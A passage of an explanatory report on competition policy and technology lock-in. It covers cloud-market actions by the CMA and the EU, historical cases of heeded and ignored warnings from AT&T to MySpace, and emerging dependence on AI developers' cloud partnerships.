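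- British customers who switch supplier can move their data out free for at least 180 days, up from 60 at Microsoft and 90 at Amazon. This applies even if they move only one service.
- Both companies will charge no more than cost for transfers between clouds that a customer uses together, and will write these terms into British contracts.
- Both will connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's, so that customers need less engineering work to use several clouds.

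The board argued that this would bring results sooner, but it kept the option of a formal investigation and promised to review progress after six months. It also decided to investigate Microsoft's business software, starting in May, because it had seen no material progress on the licensing problem. That investigation could lead to binding rules on what Microsoft charges other cloud providers.

The steps are useful, but they address egress fees most fully, and those are often a small part of the cost of leaving. The CMA wrote that the steps' effect on customers' choice "remains to be seen" and that managing programs across clouds needed more work. The reviews will determine whether the board preserved its options or only postponed a decision.

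### The EU designates Amazon and Microsoft

The European Commission opened formal investigations into both companies on 18 November 2025, with help from the Dutch competition authority. Neither cloud service met the numerical thresholds in the Digital Markets Act, but the law also lets the Commission designate a company as a gatekeeper after examining its position in detail.

The European Commission gave its provisional reasons on 25 June in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). Both companies had large, entrenched user bases that appeared to face lock-in and high switching costs, and their investment and capacity seemed to have far outpaced their competitors'. The Commission also thought that their AI tools and partnerships had become decisive in customers' choice of cloud, and that both companies kept much of the extra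 demand AI created. The British investigation had concluded a year earlier that AI played only a limited role in customers' choices, although it expected that role to grow.

On 8 December 2026, the Commission made AWS and Azure the first cloud services to come under the Digital Markets Act. According to Anadolu Ajansı, the Turkish state news agency, the Commission's reasons were that businesses in travel, health, finance and retail relied on the two platforms to serve their customers, and that technical features specific to each platform made it difficult to leave. The Commission also said the companies had led the market for about 20 years, which can be true only of Amazon because Azure had been on sale for less than 17.

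Amazon called the decision "wrong on the facts and the law" and said it would appeal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU tightens competition rules for Amazon, Microsoft cloud services*. Microsoft complained that the Commission had ignored Google's growing power. Google's share was growing, but by the British figures it was still at most a third of Amazon's or Microsoft's.

The companies have six months to comply. Kitson's *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA* (2026) explains that the rules should make it easier to transfer data, change supplier or use several at once. How much the rules will add to the Data Act is uncertain, because legislators wrote most of the gatekeeper duties for services such as app stores and search engines. Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*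 reports that the Commission is still investigating whether those duties suit cloud computing.

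## Who noticed, and why warnings did not lead to action

Somebody noticed a problem in every search, app-store and cloud case, and usually the body with the power to act knew about it too.

| Date and issue | Who noticed | Who had authority | What they proposed | What blocked it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, Google buys DoubleClick | Commissioner Harbour, rivals, privacy groups | FTC | A firewall between the two companies' data | The majority saw no harm to competition and thought privacy lay outside its powers | Noticed and declined |
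| 2007, open phones | Skype, Tim Wu | FCC, over carriers only | Any harmless app on any phone | The FCC opened one block of spectrum and never ruled on the petition | Not a missed decision point for app stores, which the iPhone did not yet have |
| 2009, Google Voice | Google, the FCC | Congress; the FCC could regulate only carriers | Approval of one app | Apple approved it in 2010 | Closest to "only outsiders noticed" |
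| 2010–11, Apple's terms for developers | Adobe, publishers, Rhapsody | FTC, Justice Department | An end to the disputed terms | Apple changed some of them | Declined, as regards the ban on links |
| 2012–13, Google's default deals | FTC lawyers | FTC commissioners | An end to exclusivity on phones | Economists thought defaults mattered little, and officials doubted the case | Noticed and declined |
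| 2009–13, government cloud contracts | Berkeley researchers, US National Archives | Government purchasers | Shared interfaces, retrievable records | Agencies had deadlines for moving in but none for proving they could leave | Acted too weakly |
| 2015, music apps | Music companies, Senator Franken | FTC | An investigation of Apple's rules | Unknown, since the FTC announced no result | Probably declined |
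| 2018, switching between clouds in the EU | EU legislators | EU legislators | Easier switching | They relied on voluntary industry codes | Acted too weakly |
| 2026, British cloud market | The CMA's inquiry group | The CMA's board | A strategic market status investigation | The board thought voluntary steps would be quicker | Too early to say |

The table has no "nobody noticed" cases, partly because historians find cases through records such as complaints and dissents. A dependence that nobody remarks on leaves few records, so the table can't show how often that happens. People also tended to notice only part of the problem. Harbour and the Berkeley researchers described how dependence could grow, whereas Adobe mainly wanted to sell a programming tool.

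### Warnings that reached people who did not act

Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor is the best-known study of a failed warning. Before the Japanese attack in December 1941, American officials held decoded cables and reports of ship movements that pointed to it, along with many conflicting and mistaken reports. She found "as much noise as there were significant sounds", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*. The important reports are easy to pick out now because everyone knows what happened next.

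This explains the cloud purchasers' inaction better than the FTC's. The Berkeley group listed data lock-in as one of ten obstacles to cloud computing, and a purchasing officer in 2009 had no obvious reason to worry about it more than about outages. By 2012 the FTC's lawyers had identified Google's phone contracts as a real concern, but the commissioners still took no action on them.

*The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) examines this gap between receiving a warning and responding to it in the prevention of international crises. Specialists in that field agree that early warning is essential, but a government that receives one must still decide to act. The CIA's *Review Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025) describes a similar distinction between intelligence services' failure to detect or report a threat and policymakers'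 failure to act on a report. It also repeats a remark attributed to Henry Kissinger: "You warned me, but you did not convince me."

Kissinger's remark may also fit the Instagram review. A 2019 opinion piece in The American Prospect cites a *New York Post* report that the FTC's chairman, Jon Leibowitz, could not get enough of his fellow commissioners to support suing. Investigators had reportedly found a document in which a Facebook executive said the purchase would eliminate a competitor. The story relies at least partly on an unnamed source. If it is right, the commissioners disagreed despite their unanimous vote, and demanding more emails might not have changed anyone's mind.

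Military warnings are an imperfect comparison, however. An attack happens on a particular day, while dependence on a supplier has no such date, so an official can nearly always justify waiting another year. Also, many of those who complained about Google and Apple were competitors who stood to gain from action, which gave officials a fair reason to discount their warnings.

### What stood in the way

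The FCC examined the app-store cases most closely, but it could make rules for carriers, not for Apple, which decided which apps an iPhone could run. The FTC's majority also cited limits on its authority when it declined to impose privacy conditions on the DoubleClick purchase. Limited authority explains little about the 2012–13 search case or the cloud contracts, where the responsible bodies had the powers they needed.

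Rules of evidence were a bigger obstacle in the two Google cases, because they made it hard to act on how a market was likely to develop. In 2008, FTC economists published five conditions for a company to extend its power profitably from one market into another by bundling products. The company must have substantial power in its original market, and the bundle must be costly to undo. The new market must have large economies of scale, so that rivals who lose customers face much higher unit costs. The two products must not be strong complements, and rivals must be unable to enter the original market easily. The economists considered all five conditions necessary but not sufficient, even together. An agency that could probably prove each condition might well fail to prove all five.

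*Google's hidden empire* (Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson, 2025) argues that the European Commission applied the same kind of test to Google's purchase of DoubleClick. The Commission concluded that Google had too little power in online advertising to shut out competitors, and that bundling search ads with DoubleClick's software would lose money. Google later combined DoubleClick's services with its own ad exchange. The paper calls the Commission's statements demonstrably false "from today's perspective", but a forecast can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. The paper's criticism of the test itself is stronger, because asking how much power a company has now will tend to clear a company whose power is growing.

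The standard of proof can have a similar effect. In an in-depth British merger inquiry, the CMA asks whether a substantial loss of competition is more likely than not. Suppose a merger has a 30 per cent chance of doing £1 billion of harm and will certainly bring £100 million of benefits. The expected harm is £300 million, three times the benefit, but the CMA would have to allow the merger because the harm is less likely than not. The cloud purchasers did not face this difficulty, because they could have asked for a tested way to leave their provider without predicting anyone's market share.

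Settling complaints one at a time mattered most in Apple's case, because each concession left its general control in place. The FTC's 2013 closure of its Google search investigation was partly similar, because Google made promises on two practices but kept its phone contracts. This pattern is harder to find in the cloud cases, where few customers complained to a regulator.

The cloud contracts fit another explanation, that nobody was responsible for the total. Each agency managed its own contracts, and none had to add up how much of the government depended on one supplier. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book that surprises include dangers "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). But giving somebody that responsibility is not enough. The EU's legislators could set rules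 for the whole European market in 2018, and they chose voluntary codes.

Users benefited from the products in every row of the table, which helps explain why the public put so little pressure on officials. It can't explain why only some authorities acted, because European users liked these products too. These benefits may also have been a good reason not to intervene, at least until the suppliers used their position to raise prices or restrict choice.

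Lobbying is the hardest of these explanations to test. According to The American Prospect, Google's representatives attended White House meetings more than once a week on average during Barack Obama's presidency, and more often while the FTC was investigating the company. A White House official asked Google for talking points minutes before the FTC announced its decision. These contacts show that Google had access, but not that it changed any commissioner's vote, and the FTC's economists had given the commissioners separate reasons to close the case. Google's competitors lobbied too. EPIC's *Records Show FTC Botched Google Antitrust Investigation* (2021) notes that Amazon and Facebook privately urged the FTC to act. Better evidence of influence would be a draft or vote that changed after a meeting, with no new facts to explain the change.

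### When inaction suits somebody

Political scientists have looked for the people who gain from drift, in which a rule's effects change while the rule stays the same. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) examines American social policy from the 1970s onwards. Most public programmes survived attempts to cut them, but the risks people faced grew, private employers' benefits became less secure, and families bore more of the cost. In the early 1990s, business groups and conservatives defeated an attempt to extend health coverage. A researcher who counted only changes in the law would miss that defeat.

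Hacker argued that much policy drift comes from deliberate efforts to stop rules being updated, not from a lack of foresight. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, add that drift can also happen without active blocking, when lawmakers lack the votes for an update or care more about something else. In American politics it is usually much easier to block a change than to pass one, and blocking is harder for outsiders to trace.

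In American phone regulation, the FCC's powers over carriers stayed roughly the same while control over a phone's software moved to Apple and Google. In the early years, hardly anyone proposed updating the rules, so there is no sign that anyone had to block an update. The app-store bill of 2022 is more suspicious because it had strong support in committee but never reached a vote in the full Senate. To show that somebody blocked it, a historian would need evidence of who asked the Senate's leaders not to schedule a vote and why the leaders agreed.

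Galvin and Hacker also found that drift gives the people it harms a reason to organise. Since they can't change the original rule, they look for a way around it, often by going to a different authority. Spotify did this by going to the European Commission, and Epic by going to court.

Béland and Powell repeat the criticism that terms like "drift" in this research often describe a change without explaining it. Calling the FCC's position "drift" correctly describes what happened to its powers, but doesn't explain why it happened.

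### Deals that nobody had to review

Most of the large technology companies' acquisitions, unlike the cases in the table, never came before an official. American law requires companies to report mergers above a certain value before completing them, with some exemptions. In 2020 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to disclose purchases they had not been required to report, and in 2021 it published the results.

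Between 2010 and 2019, the five companies made 616 such deals worth at least $1 million each, not counting patent purchases and deals made to hire staff. The yearly number ranged from 43 in 2012 to 79 in 2014. About 65 per cent of the deals were worth between $1 million and $25 million. About 85 per cent, or 522 deals, were too small to exceed the size threshold, and other exemptions could apply to the 94 that did. Counting the debts that buyers took on would have pushed three more deals over the threshold, and counting delayed payments to founders and key staff would have pushed nine over, so a broader definition of the price would have made little difference.

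Britain does not require companies to report mergers, although the CMA can call them in for review. In *Unlocking digital competition* (2019), often called the Furman Review, the Digital Competition Expert Panel, chaired by the economist Jason Furman, counted more than 400 acquisitions worldwide by the same five companies in a decade. Close to 250 took place in the last five years of that period, and the companies did not notify the CMA of any of these. The CMA considered calling in about 30 and investigated none.

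The European Commission also reviewed few of Google's acquisitions, only four out of more than 250 since 2004 by Blankertz and colleagues' count. It did not review the 2014 purchase of DeepMind, the British company that went on to develop Google's Gemini AI system. The EU's thresholds for review depend largely on turnover, and a young research company may have very little.

These figures show how rarely anyone had to make a decision, but not how many decisions would have been wrong. The Furman panel thought the large majority of the deals were probably harmless or good for consumers, and it declined to judge individual cases with hindsight. It still concluded that authorities had been too lenient. They had blocked none of these companies' acquisitions, so they could not have blocked a good one by mistake, and they had probably let some bad ones through. Andrea Coscelli, then head of the CMA,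 also asked whether blocking none of 400 deals could be the right balance.

The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many bad deals there were. Truth on the Market's *The Furman Report is a Flimsy Basis for a New UK Competition* (2020) objects that the panel's only citation on "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a rival to shut down its product, was a study of the pharmaceutical industry. Blocking far more deals would also have drawbacks. Uber told the panel that investors back start-ups partly because a larger company might buy them. LSE's *New research suggests blanket bans on Big Tech acquisitions could reduce innovation* (2026) describes an economic model in which a complete ban on platforms' acquisitions may weaken that incentive.

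Wohlstetter's problem of signals and noise applies here more than anywhere else in the table. The FTC counted 616 unreported deals, more than one a week. If 2 per cent of them mattered, an agency would have had to pick out about 12. Where the companies gave staff numbers, more than half of the businesses they bought had ten or fewer full-time employees outside sales. A short notice of every purchase would not have solved this problem, but it would have given officials a list to watch, and American agencies can challenge a merger that nobody had to report if they know about it.

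### The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give it early indications of the good and bad effects of new technologies. The OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. In its last full year, it had 190 employees and a budget of $21.97 million (AIP, *On the Edge*, 1995).

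Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, after Republicans won both houses on a promise to shrink government. Critics called it slow and biased and said it duplicated other agencies' work. Some Republicans defended it, including Congressman Amo Houghton, who praised its staff and analysis in *In Memoriam* (1995). Congress never repealed the law that set up the office, so it could revive the office by funding it again. The House voted to give it $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left the money out.

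Other bodies only partly replaced the OTA. Congress's audit office, the GAO, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, less than one a year. The OTA's total included many shorter papers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the drop was large. During those years, Google bought DoubleClick, Apple opened its App Store and federal agencies began moving to the cloud.

The OTA probably would not have changed much in these cases. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, explains in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that the office's second director tried to focus it on foresight and drew up a list of priorities. The committee chairs on its board resisted because they wanted its limited staff to work on their current business. Ordinary members of Congress had little contact with the office, and its reports often took too long. According to The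 Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*, the reports only occasionally had a clearly identifiable effect.

The office had some successes. Blair says it studied the deregulation of electric power partly because it anticipated trouble in the industry, and found that more competition was technically feasible if Congress introduced it carefully. A similar study of smartphones around 2010 could have shown Congress that the FCC had power over the carriers but not over the apps, which Apple controlled. That would have helped with the problem that nobody was responsible for the total. But a committee would have had to ask for the study, and the office stopped recommending policies after its first assessment. The study would have been less useful to the FTC's commissioners, who already had detailed advice from their own staff.

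As a rough comparison, the British and European parliaments both kept small technology assessment offices throughout this period, yet neither Britain nor the EU had binding rules on app stores or on switching between cloud providers before the 2020s.

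## Cases where action came early, and warnings that proved wrong

The companies in the search, app-store and cloud cases all ended up in a strong position, which is why people study them. Choosing cases by how they ended causes *selection bias*, because the cases chosen are unrepresentative. Suppose 100 technologies look promising and 20 become entrenched. People warned about all 20, but they also warned about 60 of the 80 that faded. A historian who studies only the 20 finds a warning every time and concludes that officials should have listened. But an official who acted on every warning would have intervened against 80 technologies and been wrong about 60 of them.

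Choosing cases by outcome also hides successful action, because a regulator who steps in early enough leaves no dominant company to investigate. A researcher therefore needs some cases where somebody acted early, and some *false alarms*, where people warned of lasting dominance that did not come about.

The American telephone network is a good place to look for early action. In the 1950s AT&T and its local companies, known together as the Bell System, owned or controlled 98 per cent of the country's long-distance facilities and 85 per cent of its local ones. By then it was far too late to prevent AT&T's dominance of telephones, but it was still early for computing, because hardly anyone yet used telephone lines to connect computers.

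### The Hush-A-Phone and the Carterfone

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. AT&T's terms of service prohibited customers from attaching anything the telephone company had not supplied, and AT&T threatened to cut off people who used the cup. According to *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (Tran, 2019), about 40,000 of the cups were in use in 1950, roughly one for every 850 Bell telephones.

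Hush-a-Phone Corporation complained to the FCC in December 1948. Seven years later the FCC sided with AT&T because it found that the company's telephone cup muffled the user's voice. The D.C. Circuit overturned that decision in November 1956 in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America*. Judge David Bazelon pointed out that a customer could muffle a call just as well with a cupped hand. He wrote that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

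This principle covered far more than plastic cups, but the FCC barely used it. It ordered AT&T to allow any harmless device, but in 1957 it let AT&T file new terms that still banned anything with an electrical connection to the network. For the next decade, when people asked about attaching equipment, the FCC cited AT&T's ban without questioning it. This famous early success therefore includes eleven years in which the regulator did too little.

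The next challenge came from Thomas Carter, a Texan inventor whose customers included oil workers far from any telephone. His Carterfone linked a telephone call to a two-way radio. The operator placed an ordinary handset in a cradle, so the device needed no wiring. Carter sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966, while AT&T warned customers not to use them. He sued, and the court sent the question of AT&T's terms to the FCC.

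Few people thought the case important. One trade publication classed it among the "cats and dogs", according to History of Computer Communications' *Computer Inquiry I and the Carterfone*. But Bernard Strassburg, who ran the FCC bureau responsible for telephone companies, decided to use Carter's complaint to attack the whole ban. Manley Irwin, a young economist on his staff, had kept telling him that computer users wanted to do things with the network that AT&T had always resisted.

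The FCC's hearing examiner wanted to allow the Carterfone but keep the general ban on outside devices, because he feared that lifting it would seriously harm the network. In June 1968 the commissioners struck out the whole ban. They objected in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) that it covered "harmless as well as harmful devices". AT&T had argued that it could not be responsible for the network without controlling every part of it, and that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The commissioners replied that AT&T could set reasonable technical standards, and that owners of outdated devices would have to adapt or replace them.

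Several things helped the FCC act in 1968. It had had the court precedent since 1956, but now it also had an official who wanted to use it. Computer companies had a commercial interest in the outcome, whereas earlier challengers had been too small to matter. AT&T had also softened its position. Its new chairman, H. I. Romnes, had said publicly that suitable protective devices could keep outside equipment from disturbing other users. And AT&T already let the armed forces and television networks connect their own equipment, which made it hard to argue that only a complete ban was safe.

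AT&T responded by requiring customers to rent a protective device for $2 to $4 a month if they used another company's modem, the equipment that lets a computer send data over a telephone line. The device prevented automatic dialling and unattended answering, which AT&T's own modems offered without it. In 1970 the National Academy of Sciences told the FCC that technical standards and certification could protect the network instead. The FCC adopted a registration programme in 1975, but court challenges delayed it by about two more years, so fully open access took about a decade to arrive.

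State regulators still believed the change did harm. In 1973 they published a study of 1,523 problem cases and concluded that customers' own equipment had lowered the quality of telephone service, according to History of Computer Communications. Much of their data came from AT&T, which wanted the Carterfone decision reversed.

The best evidence that the decision mattered is the range of products that followed. Tran lists answering machines, new kinds of telephone and, above all, modems. AT&T evidently thought it mattered too, since its lobbyists took a bill to Congress in 1976 that would have reversed both rulings. The size of the effect is uncertain, because there is no otherwise identical country that kept the ban to compare with the United States. History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967* explains that AT&T had already allowed other companies' modems on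 lines that customers leased, so some data traffic would have grown anyway. The ruling made the largest difference to people who had only an ordinary telephone line, the same people who later dialled into the internet.

### The Computer Inquiry

In 1965, Bunker-Ramo wanted to let stockbrokers' branch offices send messages and orders to one another through its computers. AT&T and Western Union refused to supply the lines. They argued that passing on messages was a telecommunications business, which required the FCC's permission. Bunker-Ramo introduced a more limited service instead.

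Strassburg expected more disputes like this one. In November 1966 the FCC opened a public inquiry into whether it should regulate computer services, and on what terms telephone companies could sell them. He later said he wanted to "let a regulatory agency be out in front" for once. The FCC then had hardly any evidence of harm, but an inquiry took few resources and did not commit it to any action.

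Analysing the answers was harder. Dunn's *Policy Issues Presented by the Interdependence of Computer and Communications Services* counts more than 3,000 pages from over sixty organisations. The FCC hired the Stanford Research Institute to digest them, but found the institute's report too technical to understand. It asked the computer-network pioneer Paul Baran to interpret the report, but he withdrew after AT&T offered his new research institute a contract. An agency that acts early can still depend on experts whom the company it regulates can also hire.

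In a four-to-three decision announced in March 1971, the FCC left data processing unregulated. A telephone company could sell it only through a separate subsidiary with its own accounts, managers, staff and equipment, and the subsidiary had to lease lines on the same published terms as its competitors. The rule aimed to stop telephone companies from using money from their captive customers to gain an unfair advantage in a competitive market. An appeals court upheld most of it in 1973.

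The FCC revised its approach in two later inquiries. Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, explains that the FCC had first tried to separate computers that ran the network from computers that people used at the end of a telephone line. Its second inquiry replaced this with a distinction between basic and enhanced services. Because the FCC had already taken up the subject, it could correct its original distinction before the market had settled.

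Oxman (1999), in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet*, credits these decisions with helping the internet grow, because companies could offer online services without the FCC's permission. Oxman worked for the FCC, and he had no comparison group. He also reports an early effect that is easier to check. During the inquiry, AT&T agreed to reduce the minimum charge for a call from three minutes to one, as computer companies had asked. A 20-second computer call was then billed as one minute instead of three.

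Oxman concludes that regulators should not act on "the perception of potential future bottlenecks". This seems inconsistent with the history he recounts, in which the FCC required separate subsidiaries to prevent abuses that it expected but had mostly not yet seen. His advice makes more sense as a warning against doing too much, since the FCC restricted the companies that controlled the telephone lines and left the new industry alone.

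### AT&T's patents

The 1971 rule on subsidiaries made little difference to AT&T, because the company had already agreed to stay out of computing. In January 1949 the Justice Department had sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm, which made over 90 per cent of American telephone equipment. The Defense Department lobbied for AT&T, whose laboratories did military research. The attorney general invited the company to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and AT&T offered to license its patents.

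The settlement of January 1956 kept AT&T and Western Electric together. It barred AT&T from every business except telecommunications and made it license all its existing patents free to nearly anyone who asked. There were 7,820 of these patents, or 1.3 per cent of all those in force in the United States. Three years later, a congressional subcommittee called the settlement "devoid of merit".

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) used citations by other companies to measure how much they built on AT&T's patents. An inventor who builds on a patent normally has to cite it, even if it is free to use. The study compared each AT&T patent with others from the same year and technical field that had received the same number of citations by 1949. Its main sample had 4,533 AT&T patents and 70,180 comparison patents.

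The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. The AT&T patents then received more from 1955, when companies could have known that free licensing was coming, until about 1960, when many of the patents expired. An average AT&T patent received 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17 per cent more than the roughly 0.115 it would have received without the settlement. Over six years and 7,820 patents, the difference comes to about 940 extra citations. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 per cent, and large, established companies by only about 6 per cent.

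A general boom in the fields AT&T's patents covered probably doesn't explain the rise in citations. Watzinger and colleagues looked at four companies, including General Electric and RCA, that gained nothing from the settlement because they already shared patents with AT&T. These companies did not start citing AT&T's patents more often.

The gains were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money, or $5.8 billion in the version published in 2020, according to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021). Both figures are upper limits, based on the assumption that nobody would have made the new inventions without free access to AT&T's inventions.

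The study found no increase in telecommunications equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. A start-up could now copy AT&T's telephone designs, but AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. The patents were of little use there until the FCC lifted the ban on outside equipment twelve years later.

In 1956 the Justice Department noticed the right problem and had the authority to pursue it, but settled for too little, so this was a missed decision point for telephone equipment. The large benefits came in fields such as electronics, which nobody had been trying to open up. When a measure proves valuable for reasons its designers did not have in mind, historians should not credit them with foresight.

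### AOL's instant messages

In January 2001 the FCC approved the merger of AOL, the largest American internet provider, with the media and cable company Time Warner. AOL ran the country's most popular instant-messaging services and had repeatedly blocked Microsoft's users from exchanging messages with its own. The FCC worried that network effects would help AOL extend its lead to video messaging over Time Warner's cables.

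The FCC therefore barred the merged company from offering video messaging over those cables until it adopted a common industry standard, signed agreements to connect with competitors, or proved that it no longer dominated the market. One commissioner, Michael Powell, dissented from this part of the decision.

The FCC lifted the restriction in August 2003, by which time Powell was its chairman. Microsoft and Yahoo had gained users, and AOL had never opened its network. Text messaging and then social networks later drew people away from all three services, and AOL closed its messenger in 2017.

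This looks like a false alarm, but the FCC acted on it, so the restriction might have prevented the danger. That is unlikely for ordinary text messages, which the restriction did not cover. Competitors grew there even though AOL remained free to block them. That effect is harder to rule out for video, where AOL could not use Time Warner's cables for two and a half years.

The mistake did fairly little harm. AOL's customers on those cables went without one video service, while most American homes still had slow connections and Microsoft and Yahoo were free to offer alternatives. The restriction also included a way to lift it, so the FCC could correct its mistake without a new law or a long trial. Forcing AOL to sell its messaging business would have been much harder to undo.

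The FCC may have identified the right mechanism but the wrong company. Two decades later, the EU's Digital Markets Act required WhatsApp to let other messaging services connect to it.

### MySpace as a natural monopoly

In January 2007 the market researcher John Barrett argued in TechNewsWorld that MySpace was a natural monopoly, meaning that one supplier could serve the market better than several. A few weeks later Victor Keegan asked in the *Guardian* whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly. MySpace was then the largest social network in the United States. Its users had spent years building their pages and lists of friends, and it seemed they would have to start again if they left.

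Facebook overtook MySpace among American users in 2009. News Corporation had paid $580 million for MySpace's parent company in 2005 and sold MySpace for about $35 million in 2011.

The warning described a real switching cost but did not account for how easily people could use two networks at once. Arthur's model also leaves this out. A MySpace user could open a free Facebook account, keep both for a year and stop visiting MySpace once enough friends had moved. Facebook had also grown one college at a time, so a new student often found most of their friends already on it, even while MySpace was far larger nationally.

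No regulator acted on the warning, and the harm from acting would have depended on the remedy chosen. A forced sale of MySpace would have cost its owner a great deal of money and achieved almost nothing. Price rules would have been pointless for a free service. Detailed duties for all social networks might have done more damage, because MySpace's owner, a large media company, could have paid for compliance more easily than Facebook could.

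Requiring MySpace to let users export their lists of friends would have been less burdensome. But it might have helped Facebook grow even faster, strengthening the next company people worried about. Export rules also carry a privacy risk, since a list of friends contains information about people who never agreed to share it. Facebook's interface for outside developers later let one quiz app collect data on tens of millions of its users' friends.

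It is also unclear whether the critics were merely early and had picked the wrong network. Facebook did become dominant for a time, although Meta won the monopoly case against it in 2025.

### Did the Microsoft case make room for Google?

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998, four months before Google became a company. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly but overturned an order to split the company in two. The settlement that followed barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers for installing competitors' software and required it to publish some of the technical details other programs needed to work with Windows. Most of these obligations ended in 2011.

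Tim Wu and others argue that the antitrust case against Microsoft gave Google room to grow. In the early 2000s nearly everyone reached Google through Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer. Microsoft could have made Google slow or awkward to use there, as it had obstructed the Netscape browser in the 1990s. They argue that the lawsuit made Microsoft's executives too cautious to try.

There is some direct evidence that the settlement restrained Microsoft. In 2007, after Google complained that Windows Vista favoured Microsoft's own tool for searching a computer's files, Microsoft agreed to let people choose a different one. But Google already led American web search by then, so this concession cannot explain how Google got started.

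Other facts count against the claim. Microsoft did not launch its own web search technology until about 2005, and it may have left Google alone before then because it did not think search was worth competing in. After that, most people still used Google, even though Microsoft's search engine was the default on most new PCs. This is weaker evidence against the idea that Microsoft might have blocked or slowed Google, because users would have found that much harder to get round than a default.

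Microsoft's former leaders also say that the case distracted them. Bill Gates said in 2019 that without it, Microsoft would have beaten Google's Android on phones. But Gates is an interested party, and he was speaking long after the case about a later market. An internal email from around 2002 in which an executive dropped a plan against Google because of the lawsuit would be much stronger evidence.

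The case probably made Microsoft less likely to use some hostile tactics, but it is uncertain whether Microsoft would otherwise have used them in time to stop Google. Even if it would have, the result was partly that Google replaced Microsoft as the dominant company, and Google then made the exclusive default contracts that a court later ruled illegal.

### Counting the warnings

The cases can be sorted by whether anyone gave a public warning and whether, ten years later, most users still could not easily stop depending on the company or industry concerned.

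| | Entrenched after ten years | Not entrenched after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody warned | 5: AT&T's telephone equipment, Microsoft Windows, Google's search engine, Apple's App Store, the leading cloud platforms | 3: telephone companies in computing, AOL's instant messaging, MySpace |
| Nobody warned | 0 | 0 |

Three of the eight warnings, or 38 per cent, did not come true. But the FCC acted on two of those three, and its action may have prevented the danger. This is most plausible for the telephone companies. Without that warning, the share that did not come true falls to two out of seven, or 29 per cent. Without the AOL warning as well, it falls to one out of six, or 17 per cent.

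Forgotten warnings could change the figure far more. People remember the warning about MySpace because it became a standard joke about failed predictions, but a magazine's warning about a company that soon disappeared is hard to find, and nobody has a reason to look for it. Adding ten such cases would raise the proportion of false alarms from 3 in 8 to 13 in 18, or 72 per cent. Even if the original eight cases were a random sample, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the 3 in 8 figure would run from about 9 to 76 per cent.

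The empty bottom row is a bigger problem. A warning is informative only if technologies that attract one become entrenched more often than technologies that don't, and nobody can check this without counting the technologies that attracted no warning. Thousands of products between 1948 and 2010 attracted no warning and faded. Some others may have become entrenched without anyone remarking on it.

A fairer sample would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as a 2005 trade magazine's list of the leading product in every software category. A researcher could then look for warnings about each product and see what happened to it. This would take a lot of work, and most of the products would be uninteresting.

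Officials may not need to know exactly how often warnings come true to choose a cheap measure. With the invented costs for the forty medical practices, requiring exportable records would have been better than waiting even if more than thirty warnings proved false for every one that came true. Drastic action would have been better than waiting only if at least one warning in eight came true, and these eight cases cannot establish whether real warnings are that reliable.

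## Where dependence on AI is building up now

Companies and researchers constantly test what AI systems can do. Far fewer measure what would stop working without them, and capability and dependence can change separately. Suppose the forty medical practices buy an AI system that answers the telephone as well as a receptionist does. In the first month the receptionists are still there, so if the system is switched off, they can take the calls, though they will be busier. Three years later the receptionists have left, and nobody remembers how they sorted urgent calls from routine ones. Switching the system off would now leave nobody to answer the telephone, even though the system is no more capable than when the practices bought it.

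Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, proposes that a technology becomes infrastructure when others organise their work around it, need access to it to take part, and can't replace it without serious disruption. This framework is conceptual and Herrera has not tested it on data, but it is still useful for sorting the evidence on AI. Most of that evidence concerns how many people use AI, and much less concerns how hard it would be to replace.

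### AI developers and their cloud suppliers

OpenAI and Anthropic have trained their models on computers rented from cloud companies that are also their investors. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report based partly on the companies' internal documents, lists the sums that were public by January 2025.

| Partnership | Reported investment | Developer's reported promise to spend on the investor's cloud |
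|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of this money returns to the companies it came from. Under a September 2023 contract, Anthropic had to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Amazon has to spend some of that revenue on building and running the computers. But one cloud company noted internally that it was risking little, because it could resell the equipment or use it itself.

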